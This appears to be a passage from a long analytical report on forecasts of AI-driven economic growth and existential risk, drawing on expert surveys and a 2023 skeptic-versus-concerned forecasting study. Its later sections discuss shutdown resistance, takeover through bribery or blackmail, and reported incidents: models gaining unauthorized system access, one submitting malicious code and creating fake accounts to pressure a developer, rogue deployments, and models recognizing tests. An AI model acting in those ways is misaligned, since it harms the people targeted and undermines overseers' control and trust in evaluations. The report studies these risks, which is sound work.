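Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. Making a task cheaper raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of the economy. If AI makes tasks worth 5% of the economy 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. That was Acemoglu's estimate, and the 5% and 14% are round numbers chosen to reproduce it. The estimate was low because most of the tasks AI could affect at the time were of little value, or AI couldn't yet do them reliably.

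Other economists got larger estimates by making different assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks that businesses could profitably automate. Aghion and Bunel used ratings of what GPT-4 could do with extra software to estimate gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. They expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

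All these estimates describe the AI of 2024 or its near future. AI can do far more now, so the share of tasks affected must be higher than Acemoglu assumed. The multiplication also works only for small changes, because it ignores how tasks depend on one another.

Suppose instead that every product needs the same tasks in fixed proportions, and labor is the only input. If AI does 80% of the work for free, all the workers can move to the remaining 20%, and output can rise at most fivefold. In general, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − share of work automated).

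| Share of work automated | Greatest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 25 years | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 5-fold | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| 95% | 20-fold | 12.7% | 34.9% |

Tasks that aren't automated limit how far output can rise, but not how fast. An economy that automated 80% of its work within a decade would grow explosively during that decade, even if the other 20% remained a permanent bottleneck. Someone who rejects explosive growth because of bottlenecks must therefore also believe that automation will be slow, that people will keep doing much of the work, or that workers can't easily move to the remaining jobs.

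Supporters of the explosive-growth case reply that the assumption of fixed proportions is too strict, since customers can switch to products that need less human work. They add that the limit disappears once machines can do the remaining tasks too. Some skeptics in the 2023 collaboration expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI's physical abilities would probably lag behind its mental ones.

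Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that books, trucks and computer chips all made it easier to produce more of themselves, and none of them set off runaway growth. Xander replied that growth had been limited mainly by its reliance on human inventors, and AI could remove that limit. Another skeptic, Dean, answered that data centers and chip factories take years to build, and doubted that manufacturers could even quintuple their output of graphics processors. Dean's objection is strong against a sudden jump within a few years but much weaker against very fast growth by 2070. Kim's examples are also inconclusive, because people still had to write the books and drive the trucks. Whether AI would be different depends on how much work only people could still do.

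### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more likely to be European than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers to correct for these differences had little effect on the results.

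The survey used the same three scenarios for 2030 as LEAP. The average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. That is a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet the economists expected the economy to grow at almost its usual rate. The table shows each group's median forecast of average yearly growth. The AI experts group combines people from AI companies and policy organizations.

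| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the late 2020s is higher than eight of nine comparable forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions, so they expect AI to have some effect. Under rapid progress, economists and AI experts together expected growth of around 4% by mid-century, about the US average from 1951 to 1973. Because growth compounds, the economists' forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than in their overall forecast. At 15% annual growth, an economy would be 16 times as large after twenty years.

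Economists most often said that such capable AI would change growth so little because businesses would adopt it slowly and unevenly. They compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. This is close to the view of AI as a normal technology. Economists also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that unrest or even existential risk could reduce growth under rapid progress, so a low growth forecast doesn't always reflect optimism about safety.

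Economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns the wealth. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, due to AI. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of the wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Even under rapid progress, the economists predicted unemployment of only 6% in 2030. Most (72%) supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

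The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn respondents toward forecasting ordinary growth. The median forecasts also don't show how wide a range of outcomes respondents considered possible. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be at least 7%, and the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that it would be at least 9.3%.

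LEAP's forecasts are a little higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a survey from June and July 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For emerging and developing economies, the median was close to 6%, compared with growth of 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off poorer countries' usual path out of poverty.

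### Capabilities or consequences?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they expect different AI capabilities, not because they disagree about economics. On this view, people who expected the same capabilities would predict similar growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by analyzing the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are.

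Researchers estimated a full probability distribution from each economist's answers and pooled the distributions. They then divided the total spread between two scenarios, rapid AI progress and all slower progress. Within each scenario, they separated each economist's own uncertainty from the disagreement among economists.

| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
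|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4% of the spread in the earlier period, because most of them were very unsure of their own forecasts. About 98% of that disagreement is about how AI would affect growth, and 2% is about how capable AI will be.

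The capability share is so small partly because these economists think capabilities make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% increases the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. If everyone believed that rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same change would increase the forecast by more than two points. The result comes from a group in which hardly anyone expects explosive growth, and the chance of rapid progress would matter far more among people who do.

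The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about effects. A quarter of economists gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, while another quarter gave it at least 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%, so a rough correction would move only about two of the 16.1 points. Economists may also have imagined different versions of the same scenario. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

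LEAP adds some independent support. Its panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. They gave rapid progress a higher probability than the original participants had, but their economic forecasts were very similar.

### Would explosive growth make people more worried?

In the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether beliefs about growth affect estimates of risk. They asked both groups whether, in some year by 2070, the world economy would produce at least 15% more than in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the best earlier year, a rebound from a recession would not count.

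The groups disagreed more sharply on this question than on most others. The median concerned participant gave such growth a 43% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The lowest forecast among concerned participants, 15%, was higher than the highest among skeptics, 11.2%. Across all 22 participants, those who gave higher odds of such growth also tended to give higher odds of existential catastrophe (a correlation of 0.72).

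Yet participants disagreed about what such growth would imply for AI risk. Ten would raise their risk estimates if it happened, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. The concerned group was almost evenly split, with six lowering their estimates and five raising them. Among the skeptics, five would raise their estimates and two would lower them.

Vincent and Stella, both concerned participants, had almost opposite views of explosive growth. Vincent thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, partly because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. She thought it unlikely that people would build AI that could transform the economy, keep it under control, and then lose control of a later system. The last row of the table shows how their risk estimates would change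 if they accepted the median skeptic's view of growth.

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 15% growth by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Overall risk | 30% | 10% |
| Overall risk with a 2% chance of such growth | 14.8% | 19.4% |

If a skeptic persuaded Vincent and Stella that explosive growth was very unlikely, Vincent's estimate of the risk would halve, while Stella's would nearly double, moving her further from the skeptic's.

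Two groups of forecasters can be divided almost perfectly by their views on growth without those views explaining much of their disagreement about risk. People who expect AI to be very powerful tend to expect both faster growth and more danger, which would explain why the two forecasts are correlated. But news of explosive growth would suggest both that AI was powerful, which raises the risk estimate, and that people had kept control of it and survived so far, which lowers the estimate.

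The median concerned participant put the risk at 26% with explosive growth and about 20% without it, while the median skeptic put it at 0.5% and 0.1%. The two groups' forecasts of the probability of explosive growth differed by 41 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the average effect of explosive growth on the two risk estimates suggests that it explains about 1.4 points of the gap of more than 20 points between the groups' risk estimates. This figure is rough because medians don't combine exactly and because concerned participants reacted to explosive growth in opposite ways that largely cancel out.

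The answer was still worth a lot to individual concerned participants. For the median one, it had 8.9% of a perfect question's value, compared with 0.02% for the median skeptic. But learning the answer would increase disagreement in the typical pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant by about 5%, by the study's measure. Four skeptics saw no connection between growth and risk. One of them, Flint, thought extinction would come from badly misaligned AI, which could happen with or without fast growth.

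LEAP's median expert doesn't expect explosive growth even if AI progress is rapid, but in that case puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. The experts may place most of this risk in futures where growth is much faster than their median forecast. If they don't, they see a substantial danger in a world whose economy would look fairly normal.

### What the growth figures show so far

Near-term growth was an even weaker crux. The 2023 participants also considered whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 10%, but neither would change their risk estimate after learning the answer. More than half of each group thought the question had little to do with AI risk. Some noted that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the United States had exceeded it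 in the late 1990s.

The threshold may also be too high to detect powerful AI. The economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 expected growth to average only 3.3% in the late 2020s, even with rapid AI progress. If they are right, AI could surpass people at most tasks by 2030 without growth reaching the threshold.

So far, economic statistics show no break with the past. From 2021 through 2025, the American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year, according to Karger and colleagues. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

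Five-year averages change slowly. If growth in 2026 were two percentage points higher than in the year it replaced in the average, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. Even the concerned group thought 4% growth by 2030 was unlikely, so ordinary growth so far gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

AI's effects might appear in the job market before they appear in total output. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young worker's employer had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it.

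## What happens after AI surpasses people

The two groups in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about growth and dangerous capabilities, but both thought AI would very likely overtake people at most mental work this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

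Both groups share this belief, so it can't explain why their risk estimates differ. If an existential catastrophe requires AI this capable, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of such AI gives the risk once it exists. That risk is about 0.13% for the median skeptic and 23% for the median concerned participant. The ratio is still about 170 to 1, so nearly all of the disagreement must be about what happens after such AI arrives. However, the 2100 deadline hides a difference in when the groups expect it to arrive. Arrival in 2035 would leave 65 years in which a catastrophe would count, compared with only ten if it arrived in 2090.

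### Other outcomes and other dates

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also surveyed both groups about a wider range of outcomes. The gap between the groups depends heavily on the outcome and date they were asked about.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 2100 | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 2100 | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
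| Existential catastrophe (final estimates) | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same wider set | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The wider set of outcomes includes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups almost agree about these outcomes over a thousand years, and differ mainly on when they would happen.

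| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over time. But the last period is more than eight centuries long, so the skeptics' figures imply a risk of roughly 10% per century until 2100, 12% in the next century, and only about 2.4% per century after that. The skeptics too seem to expect a dangerous period that eventually passes, but they expect it to last longer and most of the risk to come after 2100.

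These answers are good evidence that the skeptics don't consider AI harmless, but weaker evidence that the two groups expect the same future. Widening the question from mass death to the full set of bad outcomes multiplies the skeptics' forecast for 2100 by more than seven. It adds only three points to the concerned group's forecast, because that group mostly expects a bad outcome to be deadly. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that make life miserable, at 4% against 2%. The thousand-year totals therefore combine different fears, and nobody has a record of forecasting over such a period. The groups could also still disagree about what to do now, since someone who expects the danger in 2300 has far less reason to slow AI development this decade.

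The survey's wider set also leaves out an AI takeover in which most people survive and live tolerably well. Jhrosenberg, a co-author of the study, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team had wanted a broader definition of existential catastrophe but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Including such a takeover would probably have widened the gap in percentage points. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they had come to think a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it.

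### Far beyond people

Participants forecast when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, which was the survey's closest question to one about takeover. Displacement counted only if AI had at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Some participants added that they wouldn't necessarily consider displacement bad.

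Skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but still expected people to be in charge for another 350 years, which seems odd. The organizers made three follow-up calls to skeptics to find out why. One reason they gave was that many less common tasks might still need people. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier to automate than the physical skills any child has. They thought an AI system would need such skills to gain control of resources. Two of them doubted that AI could learn much more from text, and said they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data the way people do.

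Skeptics also distinguished between building powerful AI and using it. Their median probability that people would develop it but not deploy it widely by 2100, because of its cost or a collective decision, was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Other skeptics imagined AI remaining a tool, like the internet, or people and AI gradually merging.

The concerned group replied that a system doesn't need a body to affect the physical world. One member, Quentin, suggested that it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do a lot through computer systems alone. A government might also build a system as a weapon and then lose control of it. Others thought that automated research might take AI from human level to far beyond it in years instead of centuries.

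One result suggests that robotics matters less to the skeptics' estimates than their arguments imply. The organizers asked participants how their risk estimates would change if, by 2030, an AI system with a robotic body could assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Nine of the 11 skeptics said theirs wouldn't change. They may have thought the test too easy, since building a model car is much simpler than running a factory. But if a lack of physical ability were the main thing keeping AI from causing a catastrophe, one would expect even modest progress to raise their estimates a little.

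The time frame seems to matter more. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected that it would take a long time to build such AI, more time for it to become misaligned, and still more for it to kill everyone. For someone who reasons like this, the estimate is low in large part because it only covers the years up to 2100.

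### Harmful goals

The concerned group's argument that AI systems could develop harmful goals relies largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and stays switched on. A system might therefore resist shutdown even if it placed no value on its own survival.

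In a simple model, an AI system can end up in one of ten final situations. Shutdown leads to one of them, and staying on lets the system choose among the other nine. If each situation is equally likely to be the one that best satisfies the system's goal, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. More resources likewise help with more goals, because they let the system reach more situations.

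In the model, an AI's goals are drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Several skeptics expected AI to absorb human values because people train it on human writing and correct its behavior. They accepted that harmful goals were possible, but saw no good reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones. Gus, a skeptic, thought a superintelligent AI might be as happy doing pure mathematics as getting rid of people. Blake, another skeptic, compared people to cockroaches, which nobody has tried to exterminate worldwide.

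Two others, Dean and Ash, argued that deception and violence are expensive. Resistance makes sense for a system only if

chance of success × gain from success > chance of failure × loss from failure

If an AI would lose ten times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 91%. A weak system would rarely have such good odds, but a system far more capable than people might have them often. The argument that potential losses would deter an AI is therefore much more reassuring about near-future AI than about the AI that the concerned group fears.

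Concerned participants also doubted that careful goal-setting would solve the problem. Stella pointed out that even a limited goal can give a system reasons to gather resources, for instance to make success more certain. She also expected someone to eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, which safer systems might be too restricted to stop. Another worry was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended but behaves well in training, so the difference shows only in new situations. Stella compared this to a person learning to predict an animal's behavior without thinking like the animal. An AI system might likewise learn to imitate people without sharing their motives.

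The survey suggests that the dispute centers on AI's goals. Three of its questions were about human extinction by 2100, so the difficulty of killing everyone applies to all three. Yet the groups' estimates differ by a factor of 17 for extinction caused by people misusing AI and by a factor of 600 for extinction caused intentionally by AI. The median skeptic thought extinction through misuse slightly more likely than intentional extinction by AI, while the median concerned participant thought intentional extinction 24 times more likely than extinction through misuse.

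Expectations about AI's goals don't fully explain every skeptic's low estimate. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high. Joining the skeptic group required an estimate of extinction risk below 1%, so Gus must also have been relying on other obstacles to extinction.

### Killing everyone

One such obstacle is that people are hard to wipe out. Ike, a skeptic, thought that a nuclear war with today's weapons would probably kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. He also estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming and could survive if everything else collapsed. Claire cited Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 reachable only by air or sea.

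Kim, another skeptic, saw a tension in the concerned group's argument. A very powerful AI system would have little to fear from people and so little reason to exterminate them. A weaker one would have more reason to try but would be more likely to fail.

The concerned group answered that an AI system might not need a special motive to exterminate people. A system trying to acquire the planet's energy and materials could kill them as a side effect, as people have done to many other species. Riley thought that an advanced civilization indifferent to the consequences could cause extinction with the resources of a small laboratory. Others thought people shouldn't take comfort in being unable to imagine a method, since a much more intelligent system could presumably think of one.

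In one exchange, the two groups came unusually close to identifying a question on which both their views depended. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether it would matter if an AI system could wipe people out using less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint and Claire, both skeptics, said that it might. Pascal thought an AI system was unlikely to be able to do this if AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, but fairly likely to if growth was 30% a year. The economy would end up 66 times its original size in the first case and about 2,600 times in the second, so the disagreement about extinction depends partly on how fast each side expects the economy to grow.

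The medians give a rough idea of how much the difficulty of extinction contributes to the overall gap. An existential catastrophe would almost certainly involve the death of most people, so one can split it into two steps:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(AI kills over 60%) × P(existential catastrophe, if it does)

The median skeptic's 0.12% is 1% × 12%, and the median concerned participant's 20% is 32% × 62.5%. The groups differ by a factor of 32 on the first step, whether AI would kill most of humanity, and by a factor of about five on the second. On a logarithmic scale, the first step accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and the second for about a third. This breakdown is approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly and some people might die more slowly than the 60% question allowed.

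### Whether society would respond in time

Skeptics generally expected people to notice the danger and act. James compared society to an immune system, in which people and purpose-built AI systems would find and stop misaligned AI. He also described a "warning paradox", in which people take more precautions the more they worry about AI, so widespread alarm is a reason to forecast a lower risk. Kim became more confident in governments after they started paying attention to AI following the release of ChatGPT.

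Riley answered that the record is poor. Countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, the response to climate change has been weak, and regulators usually act years after the first problems appear. Companies also have an incentive to take risks, because they would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger. A company may accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of enormous profits.

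The two groups' forecasts of government action don't match this debate very well. The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median skeptic only 10%. Perhaps the skeptics expected governments to act only when there was something to react to, which they didn't expect by 2030. On a separate question about AI regulation, the skeptics thought action more likely, by 50% to 36%. Regulation would lower the median concerned estimate from about 28% to 18% and the median skeptic's from 0.14% to 0.10%. Both estimates would fall by around a third, so the ratio between them would hardly change.

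In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was more likely by 2050 than experts did (70% against 62%). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups thought such a disaster, if it happens, was equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

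Some panelists expected such disasters to lead to protective rules, which helps explain how someone could consider a smaller disaster likely and a catastrophe very unlikely. But after a power failure caused by faulty software, people would mostly learn to prevent power failures, which might do little to prepare them for a system that hides its goals. The smaller disaster could also happen without any AI system having harmful goals. Its threshold is so far below 800 million deaths that a high forecast for it is compatible with almost any forecast for the catastrophe.

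The 2023 question about two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first, was a harsher test of the idea that disasters reliably lead to protection, since that idea implies the second should not be worse. After working on the question for about an hour, the median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if both disasters happened.

LEAP's experts expect governments to act without waiting for a disaster. They give a 50% chance that a government will restrict an AI system's first release by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034, while their forecasts for the smaller disaster imply only about a 31% chance of one by 2035. Those who expected later restrictions thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than keeping control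 of AI for decades.

### Dangerous behavior since 2023

Skeptics often said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Nine of the 11 skeptics would become more worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and nine would if developers tried to disable an expensive system because it had sought power. But the second event would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.2%. James, one of the two who wouldn't react to the evaluators' finding, said the capabilities might barely meet the definition and discovering them would lead people to improve safeguards. The same finding would make three of the concerned participants less worried, in some cases because it would show that evaluations work.

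Evaluators and companies have since reported many instances of troubling behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The incidents show that the models had real capabilities, but they are weaker evidence about the models' goals, because the models had reason to think the targets were fake.

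A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is a problem for the argument that AI will behave well because it learns human values from human data, since a model can evidently describe those values without acting on them. Newer models attacked less, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

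METR also studied AI agents at four companies in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that work, reports that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, in which AI runs without its developer's permission. This finding is closer to what the 2023 participants were asked about, but a minimal deployment falls short of a system that can acquire resources and survive shutdown attempts in the outside world.

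Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to low in August, while acknowledging that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

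Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions. A skeptic can conclude that today's models are not about to cause a catastrophe. For the concerned group, it matters more that the low risk depends on limits to the models' capabilities, which are disappearing.

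Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, though better measurements might help. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training has taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra also reports that the incidents and faster progress have convinced some researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing down.

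It is much less clear whether forecasters' estimates have moved. LEAP's survey closed on June 10, 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first of its incidents, so the experts' 5% forecast for 2100 doesn't account for those incidents. The AI models' forecasts of September 10 came after that disclosure, but there is no earlier series to compare them with, because the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard only the next day. Neither source shows whether the 2023 skeptics have changed their minds. If they reacted as they said they would, a clear demonstration of the capabilities they were asked about would have raised the median skeptic's estimate to only about 1%, a twentieth of the concerned group's final estimate.

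## Starting assumptions and standards of evidence

Two people can expect the same AI systems by 2100 and read the same reports of misbehaving models, but still disagree about the risk, with one putting it at 0.1% and the other at 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that such disagreements come partly from the participants' worldviews. A worldview is a person's general assumptions, held before considering any question about AI, about how the world changes and what counts as evidence.

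The worldview explanation is hard to disprove. Rosenberg and colleagues reasoned that if two groups agree about most developments in AI but still disagree about the risk, something else could underlie the difference. But then any disagreement the other explanations don't account for can be attributed to worldview, even if it comes from plain mistakes or from disagreements about AI that nobody thought to ask about. To be more than a label, the hypothesis has to make predictions. It seems fair to predict that people with different worldviews will also disagree about subjects other than AI, and that they will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The researchers didn't set out to test either prediction.

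### Two starting points

The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Blake pointed out that people often predict the death of an old technology when a new one appears, but the old one tends to survive because people are attached to it or still find it useful. Ash's rule of thumb in 2023 was that any new technology widely available in 2030 should already have a consumer market. Ash thought virtual reality might pass this test and humanlike robots definitely wouldn't.

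The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. If that is the right comparison, humanity is in trouble as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people, and optimists have to explain why the outcome would be different with AI.

Both groups used reference classes, sets of past cases that give a forecaster a starting probability, or prior. A history of slow change is a good guide to most years, but not to the chance of a rare event over a long period. An event with a 0.1% chance each year has about a 7% chance of happening within 75 years.

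Humanity's survival is a more relevant record. A common formula for the rate of rare events is

estimated rate = (times it has happened + 0.5) / (chances it has had + 1)

If humans have survived for 300,000 years, the formula gives an extinction chance of about 1 in 600,000 per year, or 0.013% between 2023 and 2100. The median skeptic's final estimate for AI alone was about nine times higher, so the skeptics were relying on more than past survival. The survival record is also flawed as evidence because it includes no years with highly capable AI, and because humans could only observe a record in which they had survived.

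*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gives figures for the comparison with other species and for several alternatives. The species figures cover large animals that died out soon after people arrived, projected mammal extinctions, and island birds lost to invasive mammals. Freitas-Groff adjusts some of these figures downward because humans are exceptional.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
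|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more capable one arises | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Human extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Human extinction from a known threat, such as an asteroid or a bioweapon | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |

Both means give more weight to the figures Freitas-Groff judged more informative, and the geometric mean gives very low figures more influence. With either mean, the species comparison gives a prior more than a thousand times as high as the known threats do. The choice of reference class could therefore produce a wider gap than the 250-fold one between the two groups in 2023, even if they agreed about everything else.

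In the row for inventions, the estimate depends heavily on how inventions are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the formula's result depends entirely on the number of harmless ones. Seven harmless inventions give 6.25%, close to the top of the range, and 81 give 0.61%, the bottom of it. Someone who counts broad categories of invention will therefore get a much higher number from the same history than someone who counts each invention separately.

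Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and warns against treating it as the final word. The prior for extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined. The median skeptic's 0.12% falls inside this range and the median concerned participant's 20% lies slightly above it, though the 2023 question ran until 2100 and included collapse as well as extinction. Someone could therefore reach the skeptics' estimate from reference classes alone, but would need a further argument that AI is worse than the cases it resembles to reach the concerned group's. The same exercise suggested that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people control now, so these comparisons make a takeover much more likely than extinction.

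Critics call this kind of debate reference-class tennis because each side keeps responding with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought that conflicting reference classes should make people doubt any extremely confident starting point. That doubt applies most to the lowest estimates. The most confident skeptic ended the project with an estimate of one in a million. A forecaster who gives the species comparison only a 1% chance of being the right one, and uses the lower of its two averages, has a prior about fifty times higher than that.

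### Which claim is extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would continue to survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

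Under Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim has a low prior probability and needs very strong evidence to overcome it. Suppose evaluators discover something that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which become 5 to 999, or 0.5%. Another who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or 36%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, yet the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 35. The table shows what happens if evaluators make more discoveries of the same strength, each independent of the others.

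| Discoveries | Forecaster who starts at 0.1% | Forecaster who starts at 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 35.7% | 35 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 73.5% | 71 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 93.3% | 82 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 98.6% | 60 |
| 5 | 75.8% | 99.7% | 24 |
| 6 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 6 |

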